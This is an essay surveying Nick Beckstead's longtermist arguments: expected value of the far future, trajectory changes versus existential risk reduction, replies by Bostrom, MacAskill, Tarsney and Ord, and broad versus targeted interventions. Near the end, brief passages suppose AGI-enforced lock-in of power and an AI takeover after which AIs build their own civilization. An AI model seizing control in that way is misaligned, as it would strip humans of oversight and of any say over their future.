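# Nick Beckstead on broad and targeted ways of shaping the far future

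## Why Beckstead holds that the far future matters most

Nick Beckstead is a philosopher who studies how present actions affect people who may live in the very distant future. He earned his doctorate at Rutgers University in 2013, became a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later made grants at Open Philanthropy. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, cites his dissertation as a precedent for its view.

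Beckstead (2013) argued in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general path along which our descendants will develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. "In expectation" means that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability, and "our descendants" includes any valuable successors, human or not.

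Beckstead's claim concerns only how good the consequences are for the world as a whole. He sets aside what the present generation owes to later ones, how much it must sacrifice, and how justice or special obligations matter. His "global perspective" concerns priorities for the whole world, which may differ from what is best for a particular person to do. He also doesn't want everyone to think about the far future all day, since that may not be the best way to improve it. Similarly, a trader who follows a few simple rules may earn more than one who calculates the expected return on every deal. Beckstead calls his arguments highly speculative and says he lacks great confidence in the conclusion, but he is convinced that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

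### The vocabulary

Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The child will have a better life, which Beckstead calls a proximate benefit because it is fairly short-run and fairly predictable. The cure also has indirect consequences, or ripple effects. The parents have more free time, the school spends less on teaching the child, the child grows up to be a more productive worker, and other people gain from all of this in turn. Many economies have grown exponentially since the Industrial Revolution, so an early gain may compound for generations, and the ripple effects could then outweigh the proximate benefit.

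Beckstead describes the world's trajectory as a rough summary of how things unfold over time, which can be pictured as a set of graphs with wealth, technology, happiness or the state of science plotted against time. Many ripple effects only speed up development. Curing a child, for example, might make the child's country grow very slightly faster or bring some invention a little sooner, but the world would still move along the same curves. A trajectory change is a very persistent change to the curves themselves. Preventing an existential catastrophe is the extreme case, though a small lasting shift in moral values would also count. Beckstead uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers two kinds of threat: that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that it will survive but lose a drastic share of its potential forever.

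### The argument and its four assumptions

What he calls the rough future-shaping argument runs as follows.

1. Civilization could last for millions of years, perhaps even for billions or trillions.
2. If it could, the future has an astronomically great expected value.
3. Some things humanity could do would shape its long-run path, in expectation, to a degree that is not ridiculously small.
4. If the future has that much expected value and humanity can shape it to that degree, then what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the long-run path.
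5. So that is what matters most.

Step 3 is fairly easy to grant, because making the future one millionth better in expectation would count as "not ridiculously small." Most of the dissertation is therefore about the value judgments behind steps 2 and 4.

Beckstead estimates the value of a history that may last trillions of years by dividing it into long periods of, say, a hundred or ten thousand years, scoring each period, and combining the scores. He offers this as an approximation, so he doesn't mind that the periods could be divided differently. The scoring relies on four assumptions.

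Additionality is the principle that a period in which ordinary good things happen (there are people, their lives are good, their society is decently organized) goes better than a period in which nothing of value happens. If this were false, an empty future might be no worse than a flourishing one.

Period Independence holds that how much value a period adds to history as a whole mostly does not depend on what happens in other periods. This is a claim about value, not causes, since one century obviously affects the next. It allows the value of different periods to be added together, so a future containing a trillion periods about as good as ours is worth about a trillion times as much as our period.

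Under Temporal Impartiality, a period has the same value whenever it occurs. Many economists disagree and discount later benefits. Beckstead responds with an example from Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose work on future people informs much of the dissertation. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the earlier injury counts as more than a hundred times worse than the identical later one, which is very hard to believe. Without Temporal Impartiality, discounting would reduce the value of the distant future to almost nothing.

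Under Risk Neutrality, the value of a gamble equals its expected value, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving the future is worth a millionth as much as saving it for certain. Any given project will probably do very little to civilization's long-term prospects, so the case for such projects rests on this assumption more than on any other.

Someone can accept all four claims without being a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, because the claims leave almost entirely open how to value a single period. Accepting them also doesn't require accepting what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Someone can add up the value of periods and still deny that barely good lives make a period good, or that many such periods could add up to something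 extremely good.

### What the numbers come to

The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. Beckstead thinks it overconfident to put the chance that our descendants last that long below 1 percent or above 99 percent, and to be cautious he takes 1 percent. If they do last, they may settle around other stars, some of which will burn for as long as 100 trillion years, and no single ordinary disaster could destroy a civilization spread across many of them. He gives that long survival another 1 percent, conditional on the first billion years. The product is

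1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion expected years.

Beckstead holds that if future centuries are on average at least as good as the present one, the expected future is worth at least 100 million times as much as the last hundred years.

Suppose humanity lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. That adds a millionth of 10 billion years, which is 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. A dramatic worldwide success that made the present century go twice as well would add the value of one century, so the small cut in risk is worth 100 times as much. It also compares well with speeding up development, since Beckstead doubts anyone could bring progress forward by more than some decades.

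A cut of that size is plausible. Estimates put the chance of a 10-kilometer asteroid striking the Earth in a given century at roughly one in a million, and many scientists think an impact on that scale killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers now know where the vast majority of large near-Earth asteroids are, and could probably arrange to deflect one if they found it on course to hit the Earth.

The argument's weak point is the second 1 percent, the chance of lasting to the end of the stars. Without it, there is a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years, or 10 million expected years. The same cut in risk then adds only 10 expected years, which is worth a tenth as much as making this century go twice as well. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser asked what the dissertation had left out. Beckstead's first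 answer was that he had not defended the claim of an enormous future as thoroughly as he could have, partly because he feared philosophers would complain that it "isn't philosophy". He added that the argument would work as well with a very large number of successors as with a very long future.

The comparison also leaves out ripple effects, as Beckstead notes several times. Healthier and richer people advance technology and culture, which could raise or lower the risk of extinction, and he thinks these effects are unlikely to cancel out. So he does not claim that practical work on existential risk is better than practical work on present needs once the ripple effects of the latter are counted. He considers it an open empirical question whether to target specific dangers or improve the world more generally.

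### Objections from population ethics

Additionality fails if bringing happy people into existence does no good, as strict person-affecting views hold. These views give no weight to the interests of "extra" people. Philosophers disagree about whether extra people are, for instance, those who do not exist yet or those whose existence depends on the choice at hand. The views rest on the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. A person who never exists is not worse off for it, so adding a happy person without affecting anyone else makes nothing better. On these views, future generations matter only insofar as they matter to people alive now or in the past.

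Beckstead answers by applying the same reasoning to a child whose short life would be nothing but pain. Never existing could not be better for that child either, so creating the child would not make anything worse, a conclusion hardly anyone will accept. Defenders can revise the view to count extra miserable lives but not extra happy ones. But then a future in which nearly everyone flourishes and a few people suffer terribly is worse than extinction. Beckstead also imagines everyone on Earth freely agreeing to have no children, which makes each of them slightly better off. On a strict version of the view, there is nothing to regret in this, but he thinks the end of civilization would still be a great loss.

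A moderate view, which gives extra people some reduced weight, avoids the objections raised by the extinction cases, and he argues that his conclusion holds even if that weight is only 1 percent. His own minimum figures don't establish this. One percent of 100 centuries is one century, so the one-in-a-million cut in risk would only be as valuable as making the present century go twice as well. His argument works if the odds of a long future are well above his minimum, as he believes, or if humanity can cut the risk by much more than one in a million.

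Beckstead admits that his own position also has a problem. A philanthropist might have to choose between restoring sight to ten blind people and paying couples to have ten children who will live good lives. Most people would help the blind people. Someone who gives full weight to the value of creating extra people struggles to justify that choice, since the ten children would get sight and everything else in life.

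The other objection is that good future lives have value but matter less once there have been enough of them. This contradicts Period Independence. To test the objection, Beckstead describes a case he calls Our Surprising History. World leaders commission a cost-benefit analysis of an asteroid deflection system and decide, mostly for the sake of future generations, that it is well worth building. Scientists then discover that people from a now inaccessible region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that a great many of these people lived wonderful lives in the past. The leaders conclude that the universe has already had plenty of value and that the system matters much less than they thought. Their conclusion seems absurd, but it follows from the view that value diminishes. Even if value does diminish, this defeats his argument only if the value of an extra period falls close to zero,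 and does so early on a cosmic scale.

Not every example supports Period Independence. Suppose one last planet could support civilization for a billion years. Settling it seems more urgent if humanity has so far lasted one billion years than if it has lasted 100 trillion, but Period Independence makes the two equally important. Beckstead told Muehlhauser that he feels this intuition too, and he attributes it to a bias toward proportions. In an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), participants choosing between two programs that would each save 4,500 refugees preferred the one in a camp of 11,000 to the one in a camp of 250,000. The experiment casts doubt on the intuition about the last planet, but it gives no independent reason to think that value never diminishes. Beckstead defends Period Independence on the grounds that it does better than its rivals across the whole range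 of examples.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Risk Neutrality brings a problem that Beckstead does not claim to solve. He introduces it with a story. On your deathbed God hands you a ticket good for one more year of happy life, with a 99.99 percent chance of working. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, with a chance of success lower by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Then he offers a hundred years on similar terms, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. Accept enough of them and you hold a ticket for an unimaginably long life with about a 1 in 20,000 chance of working, and you will almost certainly die at once. (He says that 10,000 trades bring you to this point. At these odds it takes about 100,000; after 10,000 the chance is still around 37 percent.)

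Only three responses are possible. You can be timid, and at some point refuse a vastly better prize because of a tiny extra risk. You can be reckless and take every trade. Or you can give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead's view is reckless because it combines maximizing expected value with Period Independence, which puts no upper limit on how good history can be.

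Recklessness then leads to fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finite one. A reckless person will give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger finite good. If an infinite good is better still, the same tiny chance of it must be worth even more. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to assign infinite outcomes a probability of exactly zero, which Beckstead points out would mean being willing to bet your life savings against a penny that they are impossible.

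Capping the value of outcomes blocks the slide but has its own strange results. Suppose 10 trillion happy years come close to the cap. You would then have to prefer a coin toss that gives 10 trillion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails to one that gives 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. A cap also brings back the absurdity of Our Surprising History.

Because every option is this bad, Beckstead proposes to keep using principles he knows to be inconsistent, but "tastefully", as physicists use quantum mechanics and general relativity in the settings where each works. He keeps his four assumptions for finite outcomes. For infinite outcomes, he supposes that our descendants will be far better placed than we are to attain infinite goods, if these are attainable at all, so whatever helps our descendants survive and thrive promotes both finite and infinite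 goods. Where this breaks down, he would reason timidly, with a cap, though he concedes that there is no elegant way to choose one. This is a reasonable enough way to get by, but he draws no sharp line between a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction, which he wants to take seriously, and the far-fetched long shots he would generally ignore.

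## From reducing existential risk to improving the world's trajectory

Beckstead's conclusion that the long-run path matters most leaves open how to improve it. Bostrom had offered a more definite rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intends it for people who act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. By 2013, a number of people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, relied on Bostrom's argument as their main reason for working on existential risk. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) replied that the argument supports a more general conclusion than theirs.

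### The premise Beckstead rejects

"Astronomical waste" is Bostrom's phrase for the value lost when humanity fails to use its potential. As Beckstead reconstructs it, the argument begins much as his own does, with the astronomically great expected value of the future, and infers that what matters most is maximizing humanity's long-term potential. It then continues:

1. Some actions can be expected to reduce existential risk by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
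2. If so, and if humanity's long-term potential is what matters most, the best action depends primarily on the effects on existential risk.
3. So the best action depends primarily on the effects on existential risk.

Beckstead doubts step 2, which holds only if reducing existential risk is the most effective way to increase humanity's potential. Bostrom argued that proximate benefits and faster development matter less in themselves than existential risk, and Beckstead finds this plausible. But Bostrom did not compare existential risk with other trajectory changes, such as a lasting improvement in social norms.

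Beckstead therefore rewrites these steps to say that some actions can be expected to change the world's trajectory by an amount that is not ridiculously small, and that what it is best to do depends primarily on those changes. His definition of a trajectory change includes preventing an existential catastrophe, so anyone who accepts Bostrom's conclusion should accept this one too. (The Effective Altruism Forum post *Past and future trajectory changes* uses the term more narrowly, for improvements other than preventing existential catastrophe.) Beckstead admits that his conclusion is less focused than Bostrom's.

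Beckstead argues that the bigger problem is not always the better one to work on. Preventing extinction would clearly do more good than making the future one millionth better, but the choice also depends on how much effort others already put in, how hard each problem is, and what additional resources would achieve. No project can guarantee that humanity avoids extinction. One that raises the chance of survival by one in a million adds a millionth of the future's value. A reform that makes the whole future one millionth better adds nearly as much, provided humanity will probably survive. If the reform costs a tenth as much, it does almost ten times as much good per dollar. Beckstead gives no such estimate for any real reform, so this shows only that small improvements could compete with reducing extinction risk.

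### Path dependence and historical contingency

A small improvement has to last to matter on this scale. Beckstead uses the idea of path dependence to explain how it might. Social scientists call an outcome path dependent when it could easily have been different, was settled by some past event, and is now hard to change. The classic example is the QWERTY keyboard. The layout happened to suit typewriter makers, many people learned it, and there are advantages in everyone using the same one, so switching to a better layout would now be hard.

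A related idea is that some historical developments were more contingent than others. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later, so his work brought proximate benefits and sped up development. But the particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written something else, and it is now difficult to amend. Beckstead also counts the rise of Christianity as contingent, because a dominant world religion could have had different moral teachings.

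One objection is that people in the future can fix whatever problems they inherit. Beckstead agrees that this is usually a reasonable assumption, but he sees two exceptions. People whose values have changed may not see something as a problem at all, and an entrenched standard may cost more to replace than the replacement is worth. Both are believable, although the second seems likely to involve small losses, because people would pay to get rid of a large one. His examples also haven't lasted nearly long enough. The Constitution is less than 250 years old, and Beckstead says he is interested in effects much more persistent than the standard cases of path dependence.

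### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent his post to Bostrom before publishing it and included the response at the end. Bostrom objected that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best" and the analytic philosopher can rest, "having achieved perfect sterility".

He also pointed out that the concept of existential catastrophe already covers many trajectory changes. Getting permanently locked into a state far worse than civilization could have reached, such as an unending tyranny, would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. He wrote that the concept is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If many equally plausible futures differ by degrees, people need a more complicated calculation. Bostrom gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is all or nothing,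 and many civilizations that are good enough may gradually approach the best possible path.

He did allow that global values and the ability to coordinate might be exceptions, varying continuously and affecting the long-term outcome by degrees. He suggested aiming for a civilization that could be trusted to resolve moral uncertainty where possible and find acceptable compromises where it couldn't. He added that Maxipok is neutral between direct methods, such as asteroid defense, and indirect ones.

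Beckstead agreed that the central question is whether advanced civilizations converge on something close to the best outcome or settle into many different lasting states. But he thought the burden of proof fell on Bostrom's side, because the astronomical waste argument alone cannot show that reducing existential risk beats other trajectory changes unless we can be highly confident of convergence. Bostrom's point about lock-in doesn't solve this problem, because his definition of existential risk requires a *drastic* loss of potential, which excludes a future that is permanently 5 percent worse than it might have been.

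### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organization Forethought, put numbers on the disagreement. He separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent, and a surviving civilization can expect to achieve 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Then:

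- Eliminating all risk of catastrophe adds 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value.
- Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one adds 80% × 90% = 72%.

There is 36 times as much to gain from improving the futures in which we survive as from eliminating existential risk. Raising the value of those futures from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views.

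The result depends heavily on the 10 percent figure. If surviving civilizations could expect to achieve 90 percent of the best feasible value, eliminating the risk would add 18 percent and perfecting the surviving futures only 8 percent. So the question is still the one Bostrom and Beckstead identified in 2013. MacAskill is pessimistic about convergence because he thinks a near-best future is a narrow target that people are unlikely to aim for accurately.

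The figures also compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that Flourishing is hard to improve, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work have comparable priority. His preferred goal is a state from which society can guide itself toward near-best outcomes, whatever these turn out to be. He calls this state viatopia, and it closely resembles the civilization that Bostrom recommended in his reply to Beckstead.

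### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) contains the most developed case against Maxipok. It begins by dividing an action's value into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with catastrophe worth roughly nothing. Compared with a baseline of wasting one's time or money, the action adds

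(P_action − P_baseline) × K_baseline + P_action × (K_action − K_baseline).

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the part after it is its trajectory impact. One can be positive while the other is negative. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk but entrench authoritarian control, permanently making the future 5 percent less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Someone following Maxipok would form the government and leave the world worse off by 4.

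A single invented case can't refute a rule of thumb. The test is whether such conflicts are common among the most important decisions. They would be rare if Forethought's "Dichotomy" were true. This is the view that possible futures cluster tightly around two values, one near zero and one very high, and that no action can move the outcome to a value in between. Small improvements to the trajectory would then achieve very little.

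Forethought considers three defenses of Dichotomy. The first is Bostrom's suggestion that good enough civilizations converge on the best path. But an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. The second is that value has an upper limit, which most flourishing civilizations would come close to. This seems natural for happiness, but it is hard to believe there is a limit to how bad suffering can get, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are. The third is that the best use of resources produces over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use, which would make every other future nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this defense.

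It then gives two general arguments against Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may divide up the resources of the future. If one group devotes its share to whatever is best and the others do not, the value of the whole could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum, depending on the size of that share. This holds even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the rest. Someone who slightly increased the share held by people with better values would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. The argument depends on resources being divided, because if a single power controlled everything and used it all for one purpose, the future might still be either superb or close to worthless.

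The second argument is based on uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of outcomes should, on average, expect many middling outcomes. Forethought acknowledges that this may not follow. If the best futures are vastly more valuable on the view that supports Dichotomy, that view will dominate the average, and the middling outcomes on the other view will be negligible by comparison. Whether this happens depends on how one compares value across moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed method for doing so. Forethought objects that the methods that favor Dichotomy also give ever more weight to ever more extreme theories, which leads back to fanaticism. That is a good reason to distrust those methods, but the argument from uncertainty is still weaker than the one from divided resources.

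Forethought concludes that people should work on "grand challenges", as MacAskill and Assadi (2026) also propose in *Against Maxipok*. These are events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. That threshold is a thousand times the one-millionth improvement in Beckstead's example.

### Would the effects wash out?

Even if the value of futures varies by degrees, Maxipok could still be good advice in practice, because the effects of a better law or a kinder moral code might fade over millions of years, while extinction would be permanent. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney tests how much this fading matters by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs would yield about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in good health). Pandemic research would slightly raise the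 chance that civilization survives the next thousand years.

The benefit of surviving lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. A later catastrophe could destroy civilization anyway, or a new civilization could arise where ours would have been missing. In either case it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. If humanity stays on Earth, the research has an expected value of

p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r,

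where p is the increase in the chance of survival, v the value of civilization per year, r the annual rate of nullifying events, and T the remaining 500 million years or so of a habitable Earth. Tarsney deliberately chooses unfavorable figures. He supposes that all of humanity's labor for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point, which makes p about 2 in 100 trillion for $1 million. With v at 6 billion life years, the research gains 0.00012 life years annually, and it needs about 83 million years to match the health programs. So r must be below about 0.000000012. If humanity settles other stars, v grows enormously and r need only be below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

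These thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion increase in the chance of survival, and a future civilization on Earth is worth a hundred times as much per year as today's, the Earth-bound threshold rises to about 0.006. Tarsney also finds that even a small credence in favorable assumptions, such as space settlement with very few nullifying events, gives the research a far higher expected value than the alternative. But the result may then rest on tiny probabilities of enormous value, the difficulty Beckstead left unresolved in his dissertation.

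The important finding for Beckstead's revision is that an intervention's value depends heavily on how long its effects persist. In Tarsney's space-settlement model, raising r from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 makes the research about ten thousand times less valuable. Tarsney suspects that r is much higher for reforms to institutions and values than for existential risk, because later generations can undo such reforms, or carry them out themselves if we fail to. If so, a small improvement to the trajectory would need to be far cheaper or easier to achieve than a reduction in existential risk to be worth as much.

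In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that the coming century may be unlike the past. History may be like a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably before settling into one slot. Until now, rulers have died, their successors have had different values, and new technologies have upset rulers' plans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, might remove these obstacles to lasting control. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and military, store copies in many places, and regularly consult the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Settling space could also make divisions of power permanent if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer.

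Lock-in might begin before any of this is possible. A government that can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill thinks the American founders may even have achieved lock-in this way, if the United States leads in developing superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal principles. Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

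MacAskill also questions whether extinction is so special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements would be about as good as we are, allowing for them might reduce the value of preventing extinction by 75 percent. After an AI takeover, the AIs would probably build a civilization of their own, so people who believe that only the presence or absence of civilization has lasting effects can't use those effects to justify preventing a takeover. They need to judge that the AIs' civilization would be worse than ours, which involves predicting the quality of the distant future.

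In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* had conflated two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over and suppress all deviation, or decentralized competition could gradually select the fittest values. The difference matters because competition might lead to the same values wherever it began, in which case nothing we do now would affect the result. Forethought answers that future people could probably understand such evolutionary pressures and coordinate to resist them.

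The prospect of lock-in weakens Tarsney's reason for favoring existential risk reduction, since a reform that AGI enforced indefinitely would be very hard to undo. But it strengthens the case for only some of the changes Beckstead had in mind. An improvement in a social norm today would have to last until lock-in, influence what gets locked in, and have a predictably good effect.

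## The case for broad work and the case for targeted work

Beckstead places ways of shaping the far future on a spectrum. Improving education for talented young people is at the broad end, because its benefits would come through ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth is at the targeted end, because it aims at one effect. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere in between. In his July 2013 talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead described the choice as one between addressing specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's general capacity to deal with many possible challenges.

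People usually judge good works by their proximate benefits. If they accept Beckstead's argument and carry on as before, they are assuming that the ripple effects of everyday good works do more for the far future than the best targeted projects would. They would be right only if many kinds of action affect the far future. Greaves and Tarsney call this the expansive view in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They reach no firm conclusion about whether it is more plausible than the minimal view, which the standard arguments establish.

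Even if broad work is best, some priorities would change, because ordinary ways of doing good differ in their ripple effects. Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Other things are seldom equal, however, since saving a life usually costs far less in a poor country. He also thought that reducing suffering on factory farms would do very little to shape the far future. He had no measurements of these ripple effects.

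### Scenarios, paths and steps

In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin 2017), Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked Beckstead to explain the distinction again. Beckstead described narrow work as a bet on a specific problem or outcome, and broad work as something that helps in many outcomes, including ones nobody has thought of. The dissertation had instead distinguished them by how foreseeable their benefits are. The two definitions usually classify work the same way, but not always. A large store of emergency food would help in many scenarios, such as after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike, but its benefit is easy to foresee.

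EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of causal paths from an action to its goal from the number of steps along each path. Giving out bed nets saves lives by one short path, in which someone distributes the net, a family hangs it up, and it keeps mosquitoes away. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk by countless paths, all of them long. Some effective altruists therefore call an intervention "narrow" if it works by few paths and "broad" if it works by many, and "direct" if those paths have few steps and "indirect" if they have many.

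If a plan needs ten steps to work and each has a 90 percent chance, the whole plan has only a 35 percent chance. If there are five independent paths like this to the goal, the chance that at least one works is 88 percent. The most fragile plans are therefore both narrow and indirect, with few paths and many steps in each. But the paths of a broad plan often aren't independent. A campaign for better schools may have a hundred possible benefits that all depend on one change in the law. And if better schooling turned out to make the world more dangerous, having many paths would only increase the harm.

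The choice between broad and targeted work is also a different question from the one in the previous section, whether to reduce existential risk or make other trajectory changes. All four combinations are possible:

| | Reducing existential risk | Making other trajectory changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | Promoting peace between great powers | Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values |
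| **Targeted** | Finding and deflecting asteroids | Getting a particular clause into a new constitution |

Someone who follows Maxipok can do either broad or targeted work, since Bostrom regards the rule as neutral between direct and indirect methods. Beckstead expected that smaller trajectory changes would mostly require broad work, because there are many possible changes and their importance is hard to predict. Even the framers of the US Constitution, who could tell that their decisions might last, would have found it hard to know in advance which measures were best. He left open whether some of these changes suit a targeted approach. If AGI might soon make a constitution permanent, as MacAskill suggests, the wording of that constitution would be an obvious candidate for targeted work.

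### Would past altruists have done better with broad work?

The main argument for broad work is that it relies less on prediction. A targeted project succeeds only if someone has correctly identified a danger and a remedy, whereas a wiser or better-educated society can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. Tarsney says in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that there is essentially no evidence that people can make interesting and accurate predictions more than a century ahead, and considerable evidence that they aren't good at predicting social developments even a few years ahead.

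Others have supported this argument with a story from Beckstead's dissertation. Someone in 1500 reads a novel that features a telephone and decides to help future people communicate over long distances as effectively as possible. He knows almost nothing about how a telephone might work, so trying to design one would be pointless. He would do better to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, and let later generations invent the telephone.

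The EA Forum entry quotes the story in an argument that broad work has the better historical record, but Beckstead wrote it to support his view that infinitely good outcomes are best left to our descendants. He also listed three conditions for the story's reasoning to hold: future people will want the thing if it is possible at all, they will be vastly better at getting it, and there is no very effective way to pursue it directly now.

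Preventing extinction doesn't fit these conditions well. Later generations, however capable, can't avert a catastrophe that happens before they are born. For some dangers, effective methods also already exist, such as tracking asteroids. The story is good advice for goals that can wait, which may include many trajectory changes, but not for urgent dangers.

Brian Tomasik's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), which the EA Forum entry also quotes, addresses the question more directly. Tomasik imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of game theory, computation, or most of modern economics, physics and biology. He would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific issue to work on to help people centuries later, but he might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone would be important.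 The writer Gwern Branwen gives a similar example of an Englishman in 1500 who tries to prevent the destruction of humanity by spending his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have done more good by making scientific discoveries or contributing to economic growth, which eventually paid for vaccines and space programs.

These stories are persuasive about how easily people mistake the main danger, but they aren't a historical record. The people telling them chose the examples knowing how history turned out. The campaign against the slave trade was already under way in 1800, and someone who joined it would have been working on a specific issue that still matters. It also isn't obvious that people in 1500 could have recognized the right broad goals, since many would have considered stricter religious orthodoxy a moral improvement. A fair test would compare many past attempts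 of both kinds, including the failures. Researchers could start by assembling a more systematic set of long-range predictions and explicit attempts to influence the far future, as Tarsney suggests.

### Ord's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord answers the historical argument in chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk. According to the EA Forum entry, he replies that most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Work aimed at those technologies, such as nuclear weapons, should therefore achieve much more than similar efforts could have achieved in earlier centuries, when people like the man researching the Devil had no real threat within reach.

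This is convincing for weapons that already exist but less so for technologies that people only anticipate, because a modern altruist may be as wrong about the details as Tomasik's altruist would have been in 1800. Beckstead told Wiblin that people who think nobody can plan for technologies more than five or ten years away should favor broad work, while those who think some possibilities "can be reasonably anticipated and prepared for" have more reason to favor targeted work.

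Ord's other point is that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. If each doubling of spending on a problem buys about the same amount of progress, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If broad work has 10,000 times as much money, the next dollar is equally well spent there only if doubling broad work would do 10,000 times as much good as doubling targeted work. Ord concludes that people who disagree within reason about the merits of the two should still put additional resources into targeted work.

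But the total for broad work combines very different activities. Governments and families already spend a great deal on education, and almost everyone in business tries to produce some economic growth. Other broad causes get little attention. Wiblin (2016), in *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects*, points out that few teenagers aspire to improve forecasting in the intelligence services, and that few foundations work on forecasting, peace or international coordination compared with poverty. Ord's argument is strong against giving more money to education or growth in general, but it doesn't settle whether a neglected broad project is worse than a neglected targeted one.

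In another reply to Ord, *A critique of The Precipice* (2022), Sarah Weiler and three co-authors argue that the risk estimates targeted work relies on are unreliable for unprecedented catastrophes, because there is little relevant data and forecasters get almost no feedback. They recommend investing in resilience, such as supplies of food, water and medicine that would keep some people alive after any disaster, and stores of knowledge and energy that would help them rebuild. They would bring resilience up to an acceptable level before concentrating on specific risks, though they don't say what that level is. Resilience also has limits, since food stores protect people against disasters that leave survivors, but not against a hostile power that is trying to control or kill them.

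### Would faster economic growth make extinction less likely?

Economic growth is a useful test of broad work because so many good actions contribute to it. Beckstead argues that it could affect extinction risk in several ways. Earlier technical progress let astronomers track dangerous asteroids sooner. Faster progress might also take humanity past some critical stage of development before the necessary resources run out. If a long future is possible, there must be some state in which the risk of destruction is extremely low, perhaps because of better political institutions. Growth might bring humanity to that state sooner and so shorten the time it spends in danger.

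Beckstead illustrates this with a rough calculation about nuclear war. He supposes that over the next 100 years there is a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 percent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. If humanity passed through the same stage of development in 99 years, the risk of the initial war would be 1 percent smaller than before. The reduction in extinction risk is

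1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 10^−8, or one in 100 million.

Multiplying this by his estimate of 10 billion expected years gives 100 extra expected years of civilization, so the indirect benefit is far greater than the direct benefit of everything happening a year earlier.

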